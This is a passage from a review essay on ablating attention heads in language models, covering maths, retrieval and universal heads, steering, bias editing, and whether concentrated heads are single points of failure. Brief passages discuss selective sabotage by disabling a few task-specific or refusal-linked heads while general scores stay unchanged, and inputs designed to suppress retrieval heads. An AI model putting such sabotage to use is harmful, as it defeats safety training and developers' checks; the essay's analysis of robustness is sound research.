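Additivity is more doubtful. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) describes a method that estimates interactions between heads, and reports that it allows more aggressive pruning than scoring heads separately. Bair and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with their own linear method on GSM8K. The linear method found heads worth 41.1 points in 300 evaluations, and ProxySPEX found heads worth 41.9 points in 500. They could run ProxySPEX on only three layers and with a tenth of its original budget, so the comparison shows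 that a linear model can find important heads with few evaluations, but it doesn't show that interactions are unimportant.

The method also saves less computation than it appears to, because the figure of 100 evaluations counts only the best combination of settings. Bair and colleagues recommend trying three numbers of runs with three subset sizes, which takes 1,800 evaluations if no runs are reused. This is still well below the 5,120 evaluations of a greedy search, but more than the 1,024 needed to remove every head once.

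### What the models lose with five heads

The table gives accuracy before and after removing the top five heads for mathematics or coding. The coding test is MBPP, a set of short Python problems. "General change" is the average change, in percentage points, on the four general benchmarks.

| Model | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | General change | MBPP before | MBPP after | General change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
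| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.9 | 10.1 | −1.0 | 32.2 | 25.3 | −1.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.7 | 24.8 | −1.3 | 46.2 | 35.8 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.5 | 37.8 | −1.0 | 58.4 | 46.7 | −0.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 63.5 | 31.9 | −0.7 | 53.6 | 4.6 | −1.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.6 | 22.1 | −1.0 | 37.6 | 2.7 | −3.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 45.8 | 22.5 | −0.2 | 36.0 | 0.0 | −2.2 |

Removing five heads lowered the models' scores by 23 to 61 points on GSM8K and by at most 1.3 points on the general benchmarks. Removing five random heads made much less difference. In Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the GSM8K score by about 6 points, with a standard deviation almost as large, and every other score by less than 3 points.

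The result also holds under a different ablation method. When Bair and colleagues used mean ablation on the five maths heads in Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K accuracy fell by 36.3 points, compared with 40.6 when they zeroed the heads. However, they had chosen the heads by zeroing, so a search using mean ablation might rank them differently.

The results for coding were less consistent across models. The Llama models lost 7 to 12 points on MBPP, while the Qwen models lost 35 to 49 and could then solve almost none of its problems. The average also obscures some damage to other abilities. Removing the coding heads from Qwen-2.5-7B lowered its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, from 80.4 to 71.3. The search also sometimes returned universal heads, which Bair and colleagues filtered out before reporting these results, so part of the specificity comes from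 that filtering.

They conclude that larger models localise abilities more strongly, but the maths results don't clearly support this. Llama-3.2-1B lost 69% of its GSM8K score, compared with 52% for Llama-3.1-8B, and the largest Qwen model lost the fewest points in its family. Five heads are also a smaller share of a larger model's heads, so it is unclear what a fair comparison would be.

The same search worked on two narrower language skills, swearing and rhyming. Removing one head from Llama-3.1-8B (L11H2, or head 2 in layer 11, counting both from zero) cut the number of swear words in its answers by 82%. The swearing test has only 12 prompts, and results for some other models varied widely between repeats.

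If heads serve an ability, removing them should lower scores on any test of that ability. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the heads found with GSM8K lowered the score on Arithmetic, a set of bare calculations, by 60.2 points, and removing the heads found with Arithmetic lowered the GSM8K score by 37.2 points. Removing the heads found with MBPP also lowered the score on HumanEval, another coding test, by 15.9 points. But in Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model, removing the GSM8K heads lowered the Arithmetic score only from 51.7 to 49.7, and the two tests had no top heads in common. This model may have heads that matter for word problems without having heads for arithmetic in general.

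### Two heads that fetch the numbers

Most of the loss in maths accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B comes from two heads, L15H13 and L16H21. Removing just these two lowered GSM8K accuracy by 35 points. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already found both heads in an earlier release, Llama-3-8B, with a different method.

The experiments used resample ablation, which replaces a component's output on one calculation, such as "226 − 68 =", with its output on another, such as "21 + 17 =". A component counted as important if the replacement made the first answer less likely or the second more likely. Very few heads met this criterion. For addition, subtraction and division, six heads together with the MLP blocks reproduced at least 96% of the full model's performance when every other component's output was fixed at its average. Multiplication needed 20 heads to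 reach 90%.

Three heads were important for all four operations. When the model is about to answer, L16H21 attends to the first number, L15H13 to the second, and L2H2 to the operator. Nikankin and colleagues then blocked earlier attention from moving other information into the positions these heads read. Performance did not change, so each head appears to copy information about a single token.

The calculation happens in the MLP blocks, not in the heads. Nikankin and colleagues traced the answer to neurons in the middle and late blocks, and a simple classifier could read it from the model's internal state only from layer 16 onwards. Each neuron follows a rough rule. One, for example, responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Many such rules together usually favour the right answer. Removing L15H13 therefore keeps the second number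 from reaching these neurons, which would explain how one head can be indispensable to arithmetic without doing the calculation.

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, reached a similar conclusion by restricting when tokens could exchange information. In the early layers of Llama-3-8B, they replaced each token's state with its average over other calculations of the same type that had that token in the same position. This kept the token's identity and the type of calculation but removed everything specific to the other numbers. They then let the final token read from the others in only a few layers. Layers 15 and 16, which contain the two operand heads, were enough.

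Of the problems that the full model answered correctly, this restricted model got 99.5% right on sums of three numbers but only 71% on multiplication. The lower figure is consistent with Nikankin and colleagues' finding that multiplication needed more heads, and suggests that the division of labour is less neat there. The operator head in layer 2 does not contradict these results, because the averages came from calculations with the same operator.

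*Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation* (2024) similarly describes some heads that attend mainly to numbers and others that attend mainly to operators, including words such as "plus".

Finding the same heads, L15H13 and L16H21, in both Llama releases is good evidence that both search methods find something real. It is weaker evidence that separately trained models develop the same heads. Retraining can move a function to a different head, so an exact match suggests that the two releases share much of their training.

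### What the search misses

The task-specific heads are necessary for an ability but not sufficient. When Bair and colleagues kept these heads and removed most of the others, the models performed poorly.

The search also does not reliably find the most important heads. Bair and colleagues removed each head in Llama-3.1-8B individually and used the heads whose removal most reduced GSM8K performance as the correct answer. With 100 evaluations, their method recovered half of the top two, a third of the top five and a fifth of the top ten. With 300 evaluations, these shares rose to 67%, 53% and 27%.

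They argue that low recall is unsurprising because only two heads matter much and the others are nearly interchangeable. That explains the results for the top five and top ten, but not why the search often ranked only one of the two dominant heads in its top two. Chance overlaps in which runs the heads are missing from probably contribute. If each head is missing from two of 100 runs at random, there is about a one-in-five chance that some other head is missing from exactly the same two runs as L15H13, in which case the regression can't separate their effects.

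Even so, removing the heads it returns hurts performance. In one comparison, removing them lowered the GSM8K score by 48.4 points, while removing the heads found by a full greedy search lowered it by 55.4. The gap was much wider for rhyming, where the drops were 34.5 and 59.3 points. A greedy search can also find backup heads, which may explain part of the gap.

Hazardous knowledge is a harder case, though a removable module would be especially useful there. WMDP is a multiple-choice benchmark that tests knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the top five heads for each subject lowered WMDP accuracy by only 0.5 points in biology, 3.2 in chemistry and 2.6 in cybersecurity.

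Removing a single head, L0H14, from Llama-3.2-3B lowered the biology score from 64.5% to about 23%, roughly what guessing would achieve. Removing it had the same effect on the MMLU score but hardly affected most tests in other formats. Bair and colleagues suggest that the model uses this head to handle the multiple-choice format. If so, removing it would make the model fail the biology benchmark without removing the dangerous knowledge.

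### Adjusting an ability through its heads

If a head is a useful module, people should be able to control a model's behavior with it, not just damage the model by removing it. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca et al., 2025) tested whether people can use a few heads to make a model talk more or less about a chosen subject. Its method finds the relevant heads without removing any. It uses the model's unembedding matrix, which contains a vector for every token in the vocabulary and turns the final residual stream into logits.

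The search for country heads uses only the vectors for country names. For each head, the algorithm picks the vector that lines up best with the head's outputs over many prompts, subtracts the part of the outputs that this vector explains, and repeats, typically 50 times. The head's score is the share of the variation in its output that the chosen vectors explain. A high score means the head mostly writes information about countries into the residual stream.

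Flipping the sign of the eight highest-scoring heads in Mistral-7B, 0.8% of the total, made each head push the model away from the words it would normally favour. Accuracy on trivia questions with a country as the answer dropped noticeably, while accuracy on other questions declined more slowly. Flipping random heads in the same layers had no significant effect. Flipping 32 heads selected with a list of offensive words reduced toxic responses by 34% on one set of prompts and 51% on another.

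The clearest results come from LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a model that describes images. Flipping eight heads associated with colour removed 73% of the colour words from its captions, while a standard measure of caption quality fell by 4%. One caption lost the word "pink" from its description of a dachshund's sweater and otherwise stayed the same. Multiplying the output of eight sentiment heads by five produced about four times as many sentiment words and reduced caption quality by 7%.

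These experiments show that a few heads can control a subject, but not that the model depends on them. Flipping a head can do more damage than removing it, because a flipped head works against the behaviour. Basile and colleagues also warn that the method can select the wrong heads if its word list is incomplete or noisy.

*Steering at the Source* (2026) provides evidence from ordinary ablation. Zeroing a small set of heads in Qwen2.5-7B sharply reduced how strongly the model expressed an assigned persona, while its coherence and MMLU score stayed stable. Removing random heads did not have this effect.

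Removing heads sometimes even improves an ability. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, searched three models of about 3 billion parameters for sets of up to three heads whose removal raised accuracy. They chose the heads using one set of questions and measured the effect of removing them on another. Accuracy rose in all 12 combinations of model and task, usually by 1 to 3 percentage points. The largest gain was in SmolLM3's accuracy on arithmetic, which rose from 70.4% to 83.5%.

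They also offer a possible explanation for why training would produce separable heads. Their toy model has three heads and learns two tasks that require different treatment of one input feature. Task A requires ignoring the feature, and task B requires multiplying it by $a$. Since the model has no information about which task it is doing, the best compromise is to multiply by $a/2$, which leaves an error of $a^2/4$ on each task.

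Nguyen and colleagues prove that training from small random weights concentrates each feature in one head. A head's influence on a feature is a product of several weights, so a head that starts with slightly more influence gains influence faster. Once that head has fitted the feature, it leaves little error for the other heads to correct. The disputed feature has a 4/9 chance of landing in a head that carries neither of the other two features. When it does, removing that head cuts the error on task A to almost zero but raises the error on task B fourfold.

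In the toy model, then, the improvement on one task reduces performance on another. The experiments on real models do not measure performance on other tasks, so the gain in SmolLM3 may have come with a similar loss. The proof also relies on a very simple network that receives its features already separated, and Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that the proof explains their results in language models.

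### Changing only part of a head

If a head does several jobs, removing it to stop one of them will damage the others. *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (Jahan, 2026) tests a more selective method, called ROBIN, in a pilot study of gender bias. The study uses sentences about people in different professions from the WinoBias dataset, each paired with a copy in which the pronouns have the opposite gender. It measures bias as a gap, which is the average difference between the probabilities the model gives to the two sets of pronouns, on a scale from 0 to 100.

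ROBIN first ranks heads by how sensitive the model's loss on these sentences is to their attention weights. For each of the top 20, it then records how the head's output changes when the pronouns change. These differences mostly lie along a few directions, and ROBIN keeps the four strongest as the rows of a matrix $V_h$. Whenever the model runs, it subtracts the part of the head's output $x_h$ that lies along them:

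$$x_h' = x_h - V_h^\top V_h x_h$$

A head in these models produces 64 numbers, so the edit removes four of 64 directions and leaves the rest unchanged. A head that responds strongly to "he" and "she" may also help the model track whom a pronoun refers to, and zeroing the head would remove that function as well.

The next table compares ROBIN with zeroing the 20 heads that have the highest average gradient. Language-modelling loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, and its values can be compared only within a row.

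| Model | Gap: intact | Gap: zeroed | Gap: ROBIN | Loss: intact | Loss: zeroed | Loss: ROBIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 45.97 | 20.73 | 19.14 | 12.11 | 13.43 | 11.98 |
| DistilBERT | 10.78 | 2.15 | 2.51 | 13.56 | 25.16 | 14.48 |
| GPT-2 | 15.34 | 10.50 | 9.78 | 71.35 | 96.31 | 75.59 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 14.65 | 4.49 | 6.95 | 126.23 | 311.88 | 135.29 |

Zeroing heads reduced the gap slightly more than ROBIN did in DistilBERT and clearly more in DistilGPT-2, but it roughly doubled the loss in both models, while ROBIN raised it by at most 7.2%. The two methods selected mostly the same heads, so the difference probably comes from how they edited those heads. This suggests that the useful unit for editing is sometimes a few directions within a head.

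The pilot is weaker evidence that bias is concentrated in particular heads. Twenty heads make up 14% of the heads in BERT and GPT-2 and 28% of those in the two distilled models, and Jahan did not try the same edit on randomly chosen heads. Jahan also used the same WinoBias sentences to rank the heads, find the directions and measure the improvement. Scores on StereoSet, a separate test of stereotypes, did not consistently rise or fall.

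## The case that important heads are weak points

If removing five heads takes away half of a model's mathematical ability, anything else that disables those heads should do the same. The concentration that makes an ability easy to edit could therefore also make it easy to lose. Engineers call a part whose failure stops a whole system a single point of failure. The argument that important heads are weak points of this kind has three premises:

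1. A function runs through a few heads.
2. Nothing else in the model replaces those heads when they fail.
3. Some realistic event can disable the heads or make the model bypass them.

The conclusion depends on all three premises. Ablation can support the first two together, because it measures the damage that remains after any self-repair. If performance collapses, the model needed those heads and could not replace them without retraining. But the experimenter caused the failure, so ablation alone is not evidence for the third premise.

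### Universal heads

Bair and colleagues also measured the universal heads they had left out of their task-specific results. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, after zeroing a single head. "Maths" is the average of GSM8K and Arithmetic, "code" of MBPP and HumanEval, and "general" of the four general benchmarks.

| Model | Head | Maths | Code | Swearing and rhyming | General |
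|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | L1H29 | −81.3 | −63.4 | +0.3 | −37.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | L1H31 | −81.2 | −40.9 | −8.0 | −25.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | L0H31 | −5.8 | −47.0 | −6.7 | −13.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | L1H23 | −66.1 | −48.7 | −3.8 | −32.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | L1H31 | −41.8 | −31.6 | −2.2 | −23.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | L0H3 | −40.5 | −43.5 | +21.3 | −5.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | L0H27 | −19.7 | −44.5 | +0.2 | −1.9 |

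L1H29 in Llama-3.1-8B comes closest to a single point of failure. Without this one head out of 1,024, the model lost about 81 points on mathematics and 38 on the general benchmarks, and much of its text became repetitive or degenerate. It often repeated one sentence of its reasoning on GSM8K, answered every MBPP problem with the same prime-checking function, and produced strings of backticks on HumanEval.

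These results support the first two premises, but "universal" is too strong for some of the heads. Removing L0H27 from Qwen-2.5-14B lowered the model's score by 44.5 points on code but only 1.9 on the general benchmarks, so this head looks more task-specific than universal.

Zero ablation may also exaggerate the damage. All the universal heads are in the first two layers, so zeroing one can disturb almost the whole network. L0H31 in Llama-3.1-8B puts nearly all its attention on the marker that begins every text. The marker never changes, so a first-layer head that reads little else should produce nearly the same output on every input. Zeroing it would then remove a constant rather than information about the text, and mean ablation would probably do far less harm. Bair and colleagues suggest that this head may help later heads form attention sinks, but they say this needs deeper analysis.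 It is unclear whether L1H29 works similarly.

### How researchers find retrieval heads

Retrieval heads, which copy relevant information from a long input into the answer, are the best-studied example of a function that seems to depend on a few heads. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced them using the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks a question that only the needle answers. One needle was the claim that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day.

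While the model writes its answer, a head gets credit for copying a token if it gives most of its attention to a token in the needle and the model generates that same token. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set that head $h$ copied, then

$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that copied nine tokens of a ten-token needle would score 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, varying the length of the text and the position of the needle. They called a head a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. Across models from four families, about 3 to 6% of heads passed this threshold, and roughly 45 to 73% scored zero.

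They then masked (disabled) the highest-scoring heads and tested the models on new needles. With 50 heads masked, about 5% of the total, every model's score fell below 50 out of 100. Masking random heads did much less damage. Without their retrieval heads, the models still wrote fluently but made things up. For example, one recommended going to the beach when the correct answer was to eat a sandwich.

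When Wu and colleagues masked only the strongest retrieval heads, the weaker ones still retrieved part of the needle, so a model might mention the sandwich but leave out the park. Complete failures became common only as the researchers masked more heads. The second premise therefore fits the retrieval heads as a group better than any single head.

The damage also depended on the task. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, masking retrieval heads lowered scores by 9.2 to 23.1% on questions that the model had to answer from recent news articles. Masking had little effect on MMLU and GSM8K scores when the model answered directly, but lowered them substantially when it wrote out its reasoning first, which requires it to keep referring back to the question and its own earlier steps.

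### Different scores find different heads

The retrieval score only gives credit for exact copying, so it can miss heads that find the right passage without copying its words. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, instead measure how much attention a head directs from the question to the passages that contain the answer:

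$$\mathrm{QRscore}_h(q) = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{d \in D^*}\;\sum_{t_q \in q}\;\sum_{t_d \in d} A_h^{t_q \to t_d}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $D^*$ is the set of relevant passages, and $A_h^{t_q \to t_d}$ is the attention weight from a question token to a passage token. If an average of 30% of the question tokens' attention goes to the relevant passages, the head scores 0.3. Computing the score does not require the model to generate an answer.

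Zhang and colleagues ranked the heads of Llama-3.1-8B using 70 questions about long chat histories. When they masked the top 32, about 3% of the heads, the model almost never found the needle. Masking the top 32 by the older retrieval score did much less harm, even though that score came from needle tests. The two lists shared only eight heads, so masking the query-focused heads left the other 24 copying heads on the older list working, but these were not enough for the model to find the needle.

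*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* extends the search to answers that the model has to infer. If a text links a character named Yuki to the Eiffel Tower, a question about France may require the model to read "Eiffel Tower" and answer "Yuki". A head could attend strongly to the right words and still add nothing that favours the right name. The method, called LOCOS, therefore measures what each head writes. For a head producing its output at position $i$, the contribution from position $j$ to the logit of the answer token $y$ is

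$$\phi_{j} = A_{ij}\; u_y^\top W_O W_V x_j$$

where $u_y$ is the answer token's vector in the unembedding matrix. LOCOS adds up the contributions from the needle and subtracts the average contribution of equally long stretches elsewhere in the text. The resulting scores have the heavily skewed distribution described earlier.

The experiment disabled heads by replacing their queries with an average, so their attention no longer depended on the question's content. Qwen3-8B originally scored 0.401 on a test of inferred answers, where 1 is a perfect match. Disabling the top five LOCOS heads lowered this to 0.321, and disabling the top 50, which are 4% of its heads, lowered it to 0.000. Disabling 50 heads chosen by the older scoring method left it at 0.292, and disabling random heads left it between 0.358 and 0.402. Arithmetic and the recall of memorised facts stayed near their original levels.

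The damage carried over to other long-text tests. Without its 50 LOCOS heads, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on questions that combine facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on stories in which the model must track an object. In some other models, however, heads chosen by the older score mattered more for the multi-paragraph questions.

This study also tested six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, some of them larger than most in this literature. Removing 50 heads reduced the score on inferred answers to nearly zero in five of the models and to about 0.1 in the sixth, Qwen3-32B. These results show that the 50 heads matter as a group, but not that losing any one of them would be serious.

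Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, reports an equally complete loss of accuracy on literal needles. Masking 87 retrieval heads, 8.5% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B, reduced accuracy from 1.00 to 0.00, while masking 87 random heads had no effect. A Qwen model showed a similar contrast. Bayram also compared two methods of detecting retrieval heads in Qwen2.5-7B, and only 22% of the heads found by at least one method were found by both.

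These disagreements make it hard to establish that a model is robust. If an experimenter removes 32 heads and performance holds up, the function may be spread across many heads, or the experimenter may have failed to remove the important ones.

Concentration also differs between models. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, found that a small set of heads had most of the high retrieval scores in Llama-3.1-8B, while the scores were more spread out in Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B. They used answers from models with masked retrieval heads as bad examples in training, and this improved Llama the most. They suggest that in the other models the unmasked heads compensated, so the answers were not bad enough to teach the model much. This explanation is consistent with the second premise failing in some models, but the evidence for it is mainly a comparison of training gains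 across four models that differ in many other ways.

### The active heads change with each token

All of these studies make one list of heads per model. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) instead recorded which heads were copying from the needle each time the model generated a token. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 of the 1,024 heads were active at each step, and the set often changed substantially from one token to the next. Across many answers, 238 heads, nearly a quarter of the total, were active at least once. The function is therefore concentrated in a few heads at each step but spread over many more across answers.

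To test whether other heads could take over, Lin and colleagues ran the model twice for every token, first to find which heads were copying the needle and then with those heads masked. Masking these heads did far more damage than masking the same average number of heads chosen either from a fixed list of top retrieval heads or at random. They found the same pattern on questions that require combining several facts.

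In a further experiment, they masked a growing number of active heads and checked whether other heads replaced them. Once they had masked five or more, an average of 4.5 to 7 of the model's usual top 20 retrieval heads started copying. Accuracy still fell from 1.0 to 0.0 by the time they had masked 20. This is good evidence for the second premise, because other heads started copying but not well enough to maintain accuracy.

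The result is weaker evidence about realistic failures, because Lin and colleagues chose the heads after seeing what each one was doing at that step, then chose again for the next token. No accidental fault would select heads this way, and even an attacker would need to control the computation while it ran.

### Accidents and attacks

The difference between an accident and an attack is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose that a function depends on five of a model's 1,024 heads and that a fault disables ten heads at random. The chance that it hits at least one of the five is

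$$1 - \frac{\binom{1019}{10}}{\binom{1024}{10}} \approx 0.048$$

The fraction is the number of ways to pick ten heads while avoiding all five important ones, divided by the number of ways to pick any ten. The fault misses all five about 95% of the time and hits all five about once in 37 billion times. It would have to disable about 133 heads, or 13% of the model's heads, to have a better than even chance of hitting at least one important head. Someone who knows which heads are important can disable only those five.

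The same reasoning explains why removing random heads usually looks harmless. A random set of 32 heads from Llama-3.1-8B contains, on average, only one of the 32 query-focused heads whose joint removal nearly eliminated retrieval. A model can therefore lose little performance under random removal and still be vulnerable to someone who knows which heads to remove.

Concentration does not make random faults more damaging on average. If the importance of heads adds up, disabling ten of 1,024 heads at random removes about 1% of the total on average, however unevenly the heads share it. If five heads carry 20% each, most such faults remove nothing and a few remove 20% or more, whereas if all heads carry equal shares, every fault removes about 1%. Spreading the function helps mainly against an attacker, who could then remove only about 1% of it by disabling ten heads, instead of all of it.

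In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000) found a similar contrast in communication networks. They simulated two networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, every node had roughly the same number of links. In the other, a scale-free network, most nodes had few links and a small number had very many. They measured the average length of the shortest path between two nodes, which grows as communication becomes harder.

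Removing a random 5% of nodes left the scale-free network's average path length unchanged, but removing the 5% with the most links doubled it. In the even network, the choice of nodes made no substantial difference, but paths grew steadily longer under random losses that the scale-free network tolerated. A map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes behaved like the scale-free network. Removing a random 2.5% of its nodes had no effect on its average path length, while removing the most connected 2.5% more than tripled it.

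The comparison with attention heads is loose. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a later review, restates the result but covers only the pattern of links, and notes that robustness almost always depends on a system's dynamics as well. Removing a network node can disconnect other nodes from each other, but attention heads all read from and add to the same residual stream, so removing one changes the others' inputs without disconnecting them. An attacker can also see from a map which nodes have the most links, whereas finding the most important heads takes experiments. The retrieval studies show that a plausible ranking can miss many of these heads.

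### Could anything outside the laboratory disable these heads?

Ablation is artificial damage, so the third premise needs evidence that some event in practice has a similar effect. Compression, fine-tuning, unusual inputs and sabotage are candidates, but researchers have tested them much less than ablation.

The closest match is compression by removing whole layers. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, starting at the end. Scores on six tests of knowledge and common sense fell steadily, but MMLU accuracy stayed stable until removing one particular layer made it drop sharply. A real form of compression can therefore suddenly eliminate an ability by removing the components that support it. A developer would probably notice this loss, because MMLU is a standard test, but might miss the loss of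 an ability that no benchmark covers.

Bick and colleagues then examined the smallest version that still did well on MMLU, a model with about 4 billion parameters. They kept its first 16 layers whole and left just one head in each of its last two. This model answered 66% of the questions correctly. Removing either of the two heads reduced accuracy to about 25%, the level of random guessing.

The two heads work in series. L16H22 gathers the content of each answer option into that option's last token. L17H24 then uses these summaries to pick the letter of the correct answer. The pruned model needs both steps for this task, so each head is a single point of failure.

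Scores on the six other tests stayed at 39% with or without these heads. Guessing would score about 33%, so the pruned model's scores had little room to fall, and the result is weak evidence that the heads are specific to MMLU. The result also doesn't show that the full Llama-3.1-8B depends on either head, because Bick and colleagues had already removed 14 later layers and the other 31 heads in each of the last two layers. Some of these layers and heads might have compensated for the missing head. If so, pruning created the weak point by removing the backups, even though the MMLU score stayed high.

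Compressing a model by rounding its weights disturbs every head slightly instead of disabling a few, so the risk depends on whether the important heads can tolerate small errors. Bayram ran models with weights rounded to 8 bits, and OLMo-2-7B still reached an accuracy of 1.00 on the needle test. That amount of rounding evidently did not disable its retrieval heads, although coarser rounding might.

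Another kind of compression saves memory by discarding some of the keys and values a model has stored for earlier tokens. Wu and colleagues attribute the factual errors of some of these methods to the loss of retrieval heads, but they did not test this explanation. Lin and colleagues predict that a method based on average importance may discard the stored information of heads that are rarely active but essential when they are. Grouped-query attention could make such losses worse. In Qwen3-8B, for example, four heads share each set of keys and values, so discarding one set would affect all four.

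The evidence on fine-tuning mostly counts against the third premise. Wu and colleagues compared base models with versions fine-tuned for chat or for longer texts. The heads' retrieval scores correlated above 0.8 between a base model and its later versions, but below 0.1 between models from different families. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore seems to leave retrieval heads in place. This stability could also help an attacker, since a list of heads made for a public base model would probably still work on its fine-tuned versions.

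Training can strengthen retrieval heads. Ma and Okazaki masked 40 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, collected the masked model's answers, and trained the original model to prefer its own answers to the masked model's. Its average score on a set of long-text tasks rose from 46.40 to 48.68 on inputs of 128,000 tokens. When they masked 40 other heads instead, the score rose only to 47.19. The retrieval scores of the 40 retrieval heads increased by an average of 0.051, compared with 0.001 for the rest. Better long-text performance came with somewhat more concentration, which is a risk if important heads are weak points.

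Changes to how a model represents word order could also cause trouble. Most open models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate parts of each query and key at different speeds according to the token's position. Developers often slow these rotations to extend a model to longer texts. Bayram compared four models and found no sign that those with slower rotations have fewer retrieval heads, but the models also differed in other ways. In a separate test, zeroing the 32 slowest-rotating dimensions out of 128 in the retrieval heads cut accuracy from 1.00 to 0.18, while zeroing 32 random dimensions cut it only to 0.98. A change that disturbed those slow dimensions could therefore disable retrieval without removing any head, although the test ablated the dimensions and did not alter their rotation speed.

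The best evidence from intact models comes from their ordinary mistakes. In the cases Wu and colleagues examined where an unmasked model made up an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the text instead of the needle. This looks like the bypass in the third premise, but without any damage to the model. However, this is a correlation, and whatever caused the mistake may also have turned the heads away from the needle. In other mistakes, the retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong part of the text.

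An attacker might try to cause such failures on purpose. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* raises the possibility of inputs designed to suppress retrieval heads but reports no such attack. It rates the added risk from publishing the method as low, partly because anyone with a model's weights could find the heads in a few hours of computing anyway.

Someone who can change a model's weights could disable its important heads directly. They could also damage the model in many other ways, so concentration adds little to their ability to cause general damage. It matters more for selective sabotage, because losing a few task-specific heads can leave general benchmark scores almost unchanged. The same concern applies to safety training, since researchers have linked refusals of harmful requests to a small number of heads.

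## The case that other heads provide redundancy

The weak-point argument holds only if nothing else in the model can replace an important head. Sceptics object that measuring each head while all the others are working can't establish this. Backup heads get low scores under those conditions, as heads B and C did in the worked example, so the top-ranked heads seem necessary for a function that the model could perform without them.

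If zeroing a single head lowers a model's maths accuracy by 81 points, any compensation by other heads has already happened and was not enough to prevent the drop. The redundancy objection is stronger against two other inferences: that a model needs the heads that contribute most to an answer, and that it doesn't need heads whose individual removal doesn't lower its accuracy.

### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

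The best-known example of backup heads comes from indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang et al. (2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that appears only once. They measured performance by the logit difference, the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. It averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences.

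They identified a circuit of 26 heads that work in stages. Several heads detect, at the second "John", that the name has appeared before. Four others, called S-inhibition heads, carry that information to the last word of the prompt. There it steers three name-mover heads (L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0) away from "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it into the output.

Two more heads, L10H7 and L11H10, also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit instead of raising it. Wang and colleagues call them negative name movers and speculate that they keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

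Wang and colleagues found these heads by measuring direct effects. They replaced one head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, while holding the other heads at their original values. Only a few heads in the last layers changed the logit difference much, and the three name movers contributed most of the support for the right answer. A ranking based on this test would suggest that the model depends on three of its 144 heads.

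### What happens without the name movers

Wang and colleagues then removed all three name movers at once by mean ablation. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads now supplied the missing name. They selected eight of these heads, which they called backup name movers, and found that their behavior varied. Four behaved much like the original name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, and two attended mainly to "John".

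A ranking of attention heads made in the intact model would overlook those that provide redundancy, such as L10H6. Gong and colleagues found that L10H6's direct contribution to the logit difference rose from 0.07 in the intact model to 0.21 after the name movers were removed.

Even the 26-head circuit, which includes the backups, is incomplete. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and searched for the removals that made the two logit differences diverge most. The largest gap they found was 3.09, almost as large as the intact model's logit difference. The full model must therefore contain other components that matter once certain heads are missing.

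Part of the recovery came from the negative name movers. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied one of them, L10H7, on ordinary text in *Copy Suppression* (2023). When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely. In the name task, the name movers predict "Mary", so the negative heads suppress "Mary". Without the name movers, the prediction of "Mary" is weaker, so the negative heads suppress it less.

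McDougall and colleagues removed the three name movers and added up the changes in the direct effects of all later heads. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total. Unlike the negative heads, backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it and more when the name movers are gone. So only part of the compensation came from heads taking over the lost function. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue more broadly that compensation in general is the release of opposition already present in the intact model.

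This is strong evidence that contribution and dependence can come apart, but it comes from one small model and sentences built from 15 templates.

### Compensation in a larger model

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups resulted from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of the network. *The Hydra Effect* found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-family model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation.

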